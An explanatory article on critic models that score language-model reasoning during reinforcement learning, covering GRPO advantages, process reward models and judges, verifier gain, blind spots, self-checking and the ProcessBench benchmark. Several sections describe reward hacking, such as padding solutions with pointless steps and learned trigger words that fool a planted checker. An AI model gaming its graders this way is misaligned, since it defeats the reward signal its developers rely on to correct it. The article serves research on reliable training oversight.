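# Critic models that score reasoning, and the errors they share with the models they grade

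## What a critic of reasoning does in training

Current large language models write out their working before answering a hard problem in mathematics or programming. Developers improve that working through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often comes from an answer key or program tests, but it can also come from a second model, called the critic, that reads and rates the working. The model being trained is called the generator.

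Critics let developers train on reasoning that no answer key covers. But critics make mistakes, and the generator learns from wrong scores just as it does from correct ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many thousands of solutions, but blind spots, types of error the critic repeatedly accepts, do not. A blind spot should do the most damage where the generator tends to make the same error. This is a practical concern because the critic and generator often share a developer, training data or even weights.

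### From scores to a changed generator

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of three stages. The generator writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, an assessment stage scores them, and a training stage updates the generator's weights. The updated generator then writes solutions to the next batch.

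The usual way to turn scores into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one question the generator writes a group of G solutions (64 in DeepSeek's own run), and each receives a score r. The algorithm then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the group's scores and computes an advantage for each solution i:

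$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A solution that beats its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of every token in it. A solution below the average has a negative one, and its tokens become less likely. To keep single updates small, the algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new weights and under the old, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

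so that a good token stops earning credit once its probability has risen by the fraction ε. The original version also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the same advantage formula, but without the drift penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits the penalty. Both take their rewards from an answer checker. When the score comes from a critic, the penalty also limits how far the generator can move toward outputs that the critic overrates.

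Because the advantage is relative, a critic that scores every solution 0.1 too high changes nothing, as the excess drops out when the formula subtracts the mean. Errors that differ between solutions do matter. Suppose a group has eight solutions, all wrong, and the critic accepts one. The mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the accepted solution gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a lone right solution would get. The other seven get about −0.38 each. This is more likely on hard problems, where most of the group is wrong and a modest false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions that the critic accepts) can produce most of the acceptances. When all eight solutions get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong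 answer.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO, takes its baseline from a value function, which actor-critic learning also calls a "critic". This model predicts how much reward the current generator will receive, on average, from a given point in a solution onward. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model apportions credit for a reward that comes from elsewhere and does not judge whether a step is valid.

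### Why the final answer is not enough

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right or the tests pass. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure the reasoning that led to the answer. A student who drops a minus sign in one line and a second one two lines later may arrive at the right number and get full marks from a grader who checks only the answer.

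Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer through a wrong step. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had people check the steps of 200 right-answer solutions from each trained version. These checks were independent of training, since their results played no part in the reward. In the version that had learned from final answers alone, and had hardly seen a human-written solution, 12.4% of the right-answer solutions contained a wrong step, even after a reward model had picked the best of 96 attempts. With step-level training, the figure was 3.8%.

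The contrast is real but easy to read too much into. The 3.8% model had first learned to imitate human solutions. Another model that started the same way but was then trained only on final answers reached 3.7% when a reward model picked among its attempts. So the human solutions and the reward model's choice seem to explain much of the contrast. The estimates are also imprecise. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find the error and 22.8% if only one did. There is firmer evidence that final-answer accuracy hardly reflected the difference. Without a reward model, 23.5% of answers were wrong after training on answers and 22.3% after imitating human solutions.

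Proofs pose a more basic problem. The statement to prove is known from the start, so there is no final answer to match, and only the steps can be graded. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematics is written in prose, which a person or a model has to read. This is why DeepSeek used a critic to determine the reward when training its proof-writing model, DeepSeekMath-V2. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for using learned critics in general, since automatic checkers need a known answer or a specification and many tasks have neither.

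Step scores also help with credit assignment. Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so when a solution goes wrong in its last third, the update also makes the sound opening less likely. A score for each step can direct the penalty at the steps that went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that it can also penalise a mistake in the middle of a solution that ends in the right answer.

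Scores for individual reasoning steps are hard to get. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that the generator's text is fully visible, but the steps are unlabeled, and labeling them may require a human expert or a formal proof checker. A critic stands in for both by predicting what they would have decided. Because these scores are only predictions, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that they make the reward opaque and easier to game again, problems that answer checking had removed.

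### Process reward models and where their labels come from

One main kind of critic is the process reward model, which gives each step of a solution a numerical score. Developers usually start with a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score (or have the model predict a special "good" or "bad" token), and train it on steps whose labels determine what the score means.

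In the early work, people labelled the reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. They defined this as a step that is incorrect, or that would have to be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled every step before it "correct" and the rest "incorrect". They dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

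Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same at OpenAI on a much larger scale. Their data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral up to the first mistake. To find the critic's errors, the researchers repeatedly chose solutions that the current critic rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, so each contained at least one step the critic had misjudged. This method needs an answer key, which rules out proofs, and it misses solutions that reach the right answer by bad steps. Lightman and colleagues used the resulting critic to pick among finished solutions, not to train a generator, and it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems.

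Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. To label a step, a model called the "completer" continued the solution from that step eight times, and the eight final answers were compared with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label, which *Math-Shepherd* used in practice, is 1 if any of the eight does and 0 otherwise.

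Such a label measures whether the completer can reach the right answer from a step, which can differ from whether the step is valid. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers in one continuation out of ten, either by noticing the error or by chance. The probability that at least one of eight continuations recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, about 57%, so the wrong step will get a hard label of 1 more often than not. On a very hard problem, a valid step can get a 0 because the completer never reaches the answer. Liu and colleagues divide process reward models into those whose labels represent a step's value and those whose labels represent its correctness. The distinction matters when someone reports that a critic "verifies steps".

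These papers are now history, though their data and methods live on inside newer critics. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, which takes in work up to 2026, the picture is mixed:

- ThinkPRM learned from PRM800K, but through written verifications that another language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had produced.
- StepWiser takes labels from sampled continuations and uses them as rewards to train a critic that reasons in words before it scores.
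- Other developers keep a label only where sampled continuations and a language model's own verdict on the step agree.
- Implicit process reward models need no step labels. They learn from whole-solution labels and derive step scores from how much training changed the probability of each token.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also cites work by Kamoi and colleagues (2026) that gets step labels from formal verification tools. Training runs still use answer checks. Several recent methods add a critic's step scores to an outcome reward, and some let the step scores count only among solutions with correct answers.

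### What a set of step scores adds up to

For a four-step solution with an error in the third step, a critic might give the steps scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. The third score is low because of the error, and the fourth is high because that step follows correctly from the third. Comparing this solution with others, or rewarding it, requires a rule for combining the scores. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a critic that misses the error and gives step 3 a score of 0.8.

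| Way of combining | Error caught (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7) | Error missed (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The last score does not reflect the error at all. The cause is as much this critic's labels as the rule. Under the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, every step after a mistake counts as incorrect, so a well-fitted critic would have scored step 4 low as well, and the last score would have been enough. Lightman and colleagues used the last score for their outcome-trained model, which makes sense because every position in that model's training data was labelled with the verdict on the whole solution.

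The minimum step score reflects the quality of the weakest step, which is close to what one wants from a chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used it to rank solutions, and some training methods also use it to assign credit. However, it makes the whole solution's score depend on a single step. Lightman and colleagues preferred the product of the step scores, which can be read as the probability that all steps are correct. The product falls as solutions get longer, so ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60.

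Unlike the minimum, the sum can favor a wrong solution because it has more steps. A correct three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 totals 2.5 and loses to the wrong four-step solution, which totals 2.6. If the generator pads the wrong solution with a fifth step that is true but pointless, and the critic scores that step 0.9, the sum rises to 3.5 while the minimum stays at 0.2. Yet reinforcement learning tends to use some form of sum, because the algorithm adds up rewards as they come. When the generator raises this total without reasoning any better, it is reward hacking, which means that the training score rises without a matching rise in what the score was meant to measure.

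The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises each step score by the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a solution has an error in its third step and the critic scores its four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. If the group's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.25, the normalised scores are 1.2, 0.8, −1.6 and 0.4, and tokens in the four steps get totals of 0.8, −0.4, −1.2 and 0.4. The penalty falls mostly on the wrong step, but the correct second step is also penalised for the error after it, and the fourth step is rewarded even though its conclusion depends on that error. If the critic had missed the error and scored the third step 0.8, with the group's mean and standard deviation unchanged, the totals would be 3.2, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and training would make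 every token more likely, including those in the wrong step.

### Judges

The other main kind of critic is the judge, a language model that writes an assessment or a verdict. It may need no special training. A developer gives a general model the problem, the solution and some instructions, and a program extracts the score from the end of the reply. Some set-ups instead take the score from the probability the model assigns to "Yes" over "No" after it has written its analysis. Others ask the model which of two solutions is better, or give it a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one.

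The distinction between judges and process reward models has blurred. ThinkPRM and StepWiser are called generative process reward models, but they write an assessment before they score, so they behave like step-by-step judges. Liu and colleagues find that critics that write first tend to beat number-only critics built on the same base model, at least at picking the best of several solutions, and that a model's skill as a judge correlates closely with its own skill at reasoning. Judges take more computing time because they generate their assessments token by token, while a number-only critic can read a solution in one pass.

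The link between judging and reasoning means that better models make better judges. It also suggests, but does not prove, that a judge will be weakest on the problems it could not have solved itself.

### How a critic can be related to its generator

The critic can be the same model as the generator, grading its own solutions under a different prompt. Liu and colleagues list several methods that train a model on its own verdicts. Other critics share starting weights with the generator but are then trained separately. Uesato and colleagues initialized their reward models from the fine-tuned generator to speed up learning, and in *DeepSeekMath* the critic and generator came from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

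Two models can also belong to the same family, which means they differ in size or version but share a developer and much of their training text. This can easily happen unintentionally. Most of the text critics from 2025 and 2026 in Liu and colleagues' list build on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, so anyone who trains a Qwen generator with a ready-made critic will probably use a critic from the same family.

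Shared training data can link models from different families. The training data for at least four of the listed critics drew on NuminaMath, an open collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and a generator from another company may have been trained on the same solutions. If those solutions often take a particular shortcut or leave out a step, the generator may have learned to repeat it and the critic to accept it. ThinkPRM has a similar tie to QwQ-32B-Preview because it was trained on verifications which that model wrote.

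Training labels are the least visible link between a critic and the generator it grades. If the generator serves as the completer in the *Math-Shepherd* method, a step's label is the generator's own success rate after that step, so an error that it usually corrects later will be labeled as good. These labels still depend on an answer key from outside the model, unlike a model's verdicts on itself. It is still reasonable to train a critic on the generator's solutions with labels from elsewhere, as Lightman and colleagues did with human labels. It is hard to see how else a critic would learn to recognize the mistakes it has to catch.

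A critic with any of these ties is a related critic. Early results on how much the ties matter came from runs that were not designed to measure it. Wang and colleagues used one Mistral-7B critic to train two generators, Mistral-7B itself and Meta's LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 6.2 points for Mistral-7B and 6.6 for LLaMA2-7B. On MATH, a harder set, it rose by 4.4 and 2.4 points. The two generators already differed considerably in strength before this training, and the researchers scored only final answers.

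## What a critic's approval proves, in theory

A solution is more likely to be right if a critic accepts it, but how much more likely depends on how often the critic also accepts wrong solutions. If the critic accepts a share *t* of right solutions and a share *f* of wrong ones (its false positive rate), then by Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by *t*/*f*. For example, acceptance by a hypothetical critic that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds. If the generator is right half the time, 75% of the solutions this critic accepts are right, but if the generator is right 1% of the time, only about 3% are.

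### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a critic's usefulness by its verifier gain. This is the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the share of all the generator's solutions that are right:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{at}{at+(1-a)f} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at+(1-a)f}$$

The gain is positive whenever the critic accepts a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones. It also limits how much a developer can gain from resampling, or asking the generator for new solutions until the critic accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested resampling with 144 pairs of models, and the formula predicted the measured improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

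A critic's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of what its approval proves. The table compares two invented critics of a generator that is right 60% of the time.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 35% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 79% | 90% |
| Verifier gain | 19 points | 30 points |

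Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but rejecting a right solution only makes the generator try again, while accepting a wrong one makes it the result. Critic B needs two attempts per acceptance on average and critic A about one and a half, but the extra attempts are often worth making for 11 more points of correctness. In the extreme case, a critic that accepts everything from a generator that is right 95% of the time is 95% accurate but has a gain of zero.

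Pooling solutions from many problems can also overstate the gain. Suppose the generator averages 60% because it solves half of the problems every time and the other half 20% of the time. If critic A has the same error rates on both halves, resampling leaves the easy half at 100% and raises the hard half to 39%. Overall accuracy therefore rises by about 10 points. The pooled calculation gives 19 because the easy problems supply two thirds of the accepted solutions. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so the gain on each problem matters more for training than the pooled figure.

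### Chance misses and blind spots

A critic may accept a wrong solution by chance and catch the error on a second reading. Or the error may fall in a blind spot, and the critic will accept it every time. Suppose a share *b* of the generator's wrong solutions fall in blind spots, and the critic misses each of the others with probability *m* per reading. A developer can have the critic read each solution *n* times and reject it if any reading finds an error. DeepSeek relied on a form of repeated verification in DeepSeekMath-V2. If the readings are independent, wrong solutions pass at the rate

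$$f_n = b + (1-b)\,m^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. The next table illustrates this with *b* = 0.1, *m* = 0.5, a generator that is right 60% of the time, and a critic that raises a false alarm on 5% of its readings of correct solutions.

| Readings | Wrong solutions that pass | Right solutions that pass | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% | 72% |
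| 2 | 33% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 16% | 81% | 89% |
| 8 | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| 16 | 10% | 44% | 87% |

The first few readings help a lot. By the eighth, almost all the wrong solutions that still pass are in the critic's blind spots, and further readings mainly reject correct solutions, so the quality of the accepted set starts to fall. A majority vote would keep the correct solutions, but it filters out only errors that the critic catches more than half the time, so it wouldn't remove the chance misses in this example.

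A single reading cannot show whether a critic missed an error by chance or because of a blind spot. A critic with no blind spots that misses each error 55% of the time has the same false positive rate as the critic in the table, and eight readings would reduce that rate to below 1%. If the whole 55% came from blind spots, eight readings would leave the rate unchanged. Real errors probably vary in how likely the critic is to miss them. If it misses an error 95% of the time, it will still miss that error in all eight readings about two times in three, so for most purposes that error is a blind spot too.

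The size of *b* also depends on the generator. Suppose a critic always accepts a division by a quantity that could be zero. If this error accounts for 2% of one generator's wrong solutions and 40% of another's, the same critic has a *b* of at least 0.02 for the first generator and at least 0.4 for the second. Related critics are a concern in theory because they may accept the errors their generator makes often.

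Overlap between blind spots also limits what a second critic can add. If two critics each miss 10% of wrong solutions, only 1% get past both when their blind spots are unrelated, but the full 10% do when their blind spots are the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites an estimate that nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes.

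### What training does with chance errors

If a critic made only chance errors, training would mostly be slower. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a critic that accepts every wrong solution with the same probability *f* and every right one with probability *t*. In the simplest version, the share *p* of wrong solutions to a problem changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

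where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Since everything else is positive, the sign of *t* − *f* decides the direction. When *t* exceeds *f*, wrong solutions die out, and the critic's errors affect only how long this takes. When *f* exceeds *t*, the wrong solutions take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the program tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after training on clean verdicts. It reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of right programs, but only 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones, although the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong programs (*t* − *f*) was 0.3 in both cases. When the checker accepted wrong programs more often than right ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%. These results support the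 predicted direction of learning, but the runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they do not show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports even more tolerance of verifier errors. When the verifier rejected 5% of correct programs, raising its false positive rate from 5% to 40% lowered the best average test score only from 0.892 to 0.887. Each score is the peak of a single run, so it would not show any later decline.

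### What training does with a blind spot

The model of chance errors gives every wrong solution the same probability of acceptance. A blind spot gives one type of wrong solution the same reward as a right one. To see what follows, it helps to bring back the drift penalty, with the generator before training as the reference. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best attainable distribution over solutions *y* is

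$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from this distribution. Dividing the formula for one solution by the formula for another gives

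$$\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the critic gives both solutions the same reward, the exponential equals one and their ratio stays where it was before training.

Suppose that on a hard problem the generator finds the right solution 0.1% of the time and makes one particular error 10% of the time, and the critic accepts only these two. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an accepted solution over a rejected one by about 22,000. Rejected solutions almost vanish, but the right solution and the accepted error keep their ratio of 1 to 100, so the error ends up as 99% of the generator's solutions. The average score the critic gives rises from 10% to almost 100%.

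The next table compares this critic with one whose errors are random. At the start of training, both accept every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones, and both are 90% accurate.

| Critic | Right solutions before training | Right solutions after training |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.1% | 96% |
| Accepts any wrong solution with probability 10% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Always accepts one error that makes up 10% of solutions | 0.1% | 1% |

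The chance errors do little harm because no particular wrong solution is reliably accepted, so the right one receives a higher reward on average. They still do some harm, since the penalty stops training before the right solution takes over completely. Rad and colleagues find the same in their model, where a penalty leads to a stable mixture that depends on *t* − *f*.

In the last row, accuracy rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, so even an independent check against known answers would show progress while the generator converged on a wrong answer. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference distribution with the rejected solutions removed, and its accuracy is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the critic's verdicts are fixed, this kind of training can therefore raise accuracy on a problem by at most the verifier gain.

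The same blind spot does little harm on an easy problem. If the model starts out giving the right solution 60% of the time and the error the critic accepts 3% of the time, it will be right about 95% of the time by the end of training.

Dropping the penalty, as some methods do, probably makes this worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty merely opposes this pressure. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of right solution earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others, because the generator samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. Their derivation uses only the rewards, so it should apply equally to an error that the critic always accepts. In the invented example,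 a group of 64 solutions would almost always contain the accepted error but would contain the right solution only about 6% of the time, so the ratio would move beyond 1 to 100.

### Which accepted errors grow

This calculation leaves out how a generator can learn new ways to get the critic's approval. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, but that no theory like Rad and colleagues' yet covers errors that a generator can learn to trigger. The best evidence on these errors comes from a set of controlled experiments.

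In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. They planted errors in an exact answer checker, so they always knew the true accuracy. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker also accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean checker.

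The difference depended mostly on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than the model's other attempts. Egashira and colleagues call the second property the trigger's conditional advantage. Common triggers tied to worse answers led to collapse, while rare ones tied to worse answers died out before they could do harm. A blind spot therefore does harm only if the generator already makes the error often enough for training to reinforce it, as in the invented example, where the error started at 10%. A critic related to the generator might meet this condition more often, since its blind spots would tend to coincide with errors the generator already makes.

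The false positive rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value. When Egashira and colleagues kept only the upper or lower half of that range, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. Using the exact checker on a tenth of the training steps turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it on half of them.

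Planted keywords are cruder than the blind spots of a model that reads reasoning, and flaws that arise naturally can do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined program tests with natural flaws that let some wrong programs pass. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training in any of three model families. This agrees with the theory of Rad and colleagues, because the tests still accepted right programs more often than wrong ones. But the theory also predicts that this share should disappear, and it clearly shrank in only one family. Close to half of the reward for programs that should have failed went to programs with real bugs, mostly in a predictable set of tasks. Training therefore kept rewarding errors on some problems, even though the average looked harmless.

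### The case for checking your own work

A critic may not need to be independent of the generator, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A proposed root of an equation can be checked by substituting it and doing the arithmetic, and a reader can check a proof by following its steps without having to find them. A model may therefore recognise a good solution that it would rarely write.

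A generator can also make an error by chance, since each solution is one random sample, and the same model may not repeat the error when it reads the solution as a critic. Even a weak critic can help, because training can combine many of its verdicts into a useful signal if it accepts right solutions even slightly more often than wrong ones. Errors that both the generator and the critic tend to miss would remain, but the critic could still remove others.

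Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give this argument a precise form. Give each solution a weight *w* based on the critic's score, and let *u* be its true quality. Their generation-verification gap is the average quality after reweighting minus the average quality before. For a single problem, this works out as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

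Let *u* be a solution's quality and *w* the weight a critic's verdict gives it. The gap is the weighted average of *u* minus its unweighted average. If *w* is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones, and *u* records whether the solution is right, the gap is the verifier gain. If *w* is exp(score/β), the gap is the improvement in average quality at the optimum of training with a KL penalty. In both cases the gap is positive when the weights correlate positively with quality, and a model's verdicts on its own solutions can meet that condition.

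Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, before any training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and scored them itself. On mathematics problems, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B showed no positive gap under nearly any scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems. The medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned in words before scoring. As a fraction of the possible improvement, the gap grew with the computing power used in pre-training, at least under some scoring methods. However, Lu and colleagues measured almost no gain when newer models trained for reasoning checked themselves, possibly because these models already check their work while solving.

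The argument shows that self-checking can add information. But its condition is weak enough to hold even in the invented hard problem, where the critic's verdicts correlate with correctness and accuracy rises, yet 99% of the approved solutions are wrong. A positive gap means that approved solutions are better on average than the generator's usual ones. To trust an individual approval, one also needs to know how common the wrong solutions the critic accepts are compared with correct ones.

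In the same example, the gap nearly disappears after training because the critic accepts almost everything, which makes the weights almost equal, yet accuracy is still 1%. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds of self-training, while the solutions became less diverse. A gap could shrink because the generator has few errors left or because the critic can no longer detect the ones that remain, and only an independent check can distinguish the two.

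### Where the solver-verifier gap model predicts that progress stops

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict the whole course of self-training. In each round, a model writes several solutions to a problem and scores them. It discards those with low scores and trains on the remaining solution in which it is most confident per token. The solver's uncertainty, *U*ₛ, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to an ordinary solution of its own. The verifier's uncertainty, *U*ᵥ, is the same quantity for the selected solutions. They treat lower uncertainty as a sign of greater capability and define the gap as *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ.

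The model assumes that this gap drives both kinds of improvement:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - c$$

Here *E* is a kind of pressure that grows with the gap, β is a rate of improvement unrelated to the penalty strength above, and *k* and *c* come from approximating the pressure by a straight line. Sun and colleagues also assume that the verifier starts ahead and that the solver improves faster, so α is greater than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards *c*/*k*, and the solver's uncertainty approaches

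$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{c}{k}\right)$$

where *G*₀ is the starting gap. For example, let the solver start at 100 and the verifier at 80, in arbitrary units, with α twice β and a final gap of 5. The solver ends at 70 and the verifier at 65. If the verifier never improved, the solver would stop at 85. In this model, a larger initial advantage for the verifier allows more progress, and so does a verifier that improves along with the solver.

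The remaining gap of *c*/*k* is doubtful because it comes from the straight-line approximation. Before introducing that approximation, Sun and colleagues assume that the pressure is zero only when the gap is zero, which would mean that the gap eventually closes completely. Their measurements on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did lie close to a straight line, and exponential curves fitted ten rounds of its training well. But many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. The researchers call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn.

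Its use of uncertainty to measure capability is a bigger problem for anyone interested in blind spots. A generator that settles on one error the critic accepts becomes more certain, and this would count as improvement under that measure. In the runs, certainty and accuracy did rise together, with Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems going from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable stand-in for capability on these problems, where Phi-4-mini already found many right answers, but the results do not cover problems on which it almost always fails.

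Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected solutions with solutions from a stronger outside model, DeepSeek-V3. Their equations predict that this will raise the limit if the outside model is better, and that the timing will hardly matter. Supplying the outside solutions early, late or evenly changed final accuracy by at most 2.2 points. On MATH, they raised accuracy over self-training alone by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where self-training had already brought both models within three points of DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, they raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.8.

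## Tests of critics on reasoning with known errors

The value of a critic's approval depends on which wrong solutions it accepts. Researchers can test this by giving critics a fixed set of solutions in which people have already marked the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems for this purpose. For each one, the critic must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

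### Naming the first wrong step

The problems in ProcessBench come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with a reference solution available. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications.

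One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. A critic gets credit only if it identifies the step that uses this rule. Later steps have no labels, because a step can follow correctly from a false premise.

Three annotators had to agree on each label. If the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and eventually discarded about 30% of the solutions. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes solutions that experts found hard to judge, which may contain the subtle errors that critics are most likely to miss.

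The score combines two accuracies. Let *e* be the share of wrong solutions in which the critic names the right step, and *c* the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ec}{e+c}$$

The score stays low if either accuracy is low. A critic with *e* = 4% and *c* = 95% scores 7.7, and one that accepts every solution scores 0. A critic also loses credit if it rejects a wrong solution but identifies the wrong step as the error, so 100% − *e* is only an upper limit on the false positive rate.

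The table shows the scores of six critics on the four sets. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and report its scores in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The other scores come from the original benchmark paper.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
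| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (judge) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Every critic does worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but the drop is about 11 points for o1-mini and about 50 for Skywork's critic. A critic that looks dependable on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. Liu and colleagues find in their survey that critics that give only a number, in particular, often do worse on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and solution formats.

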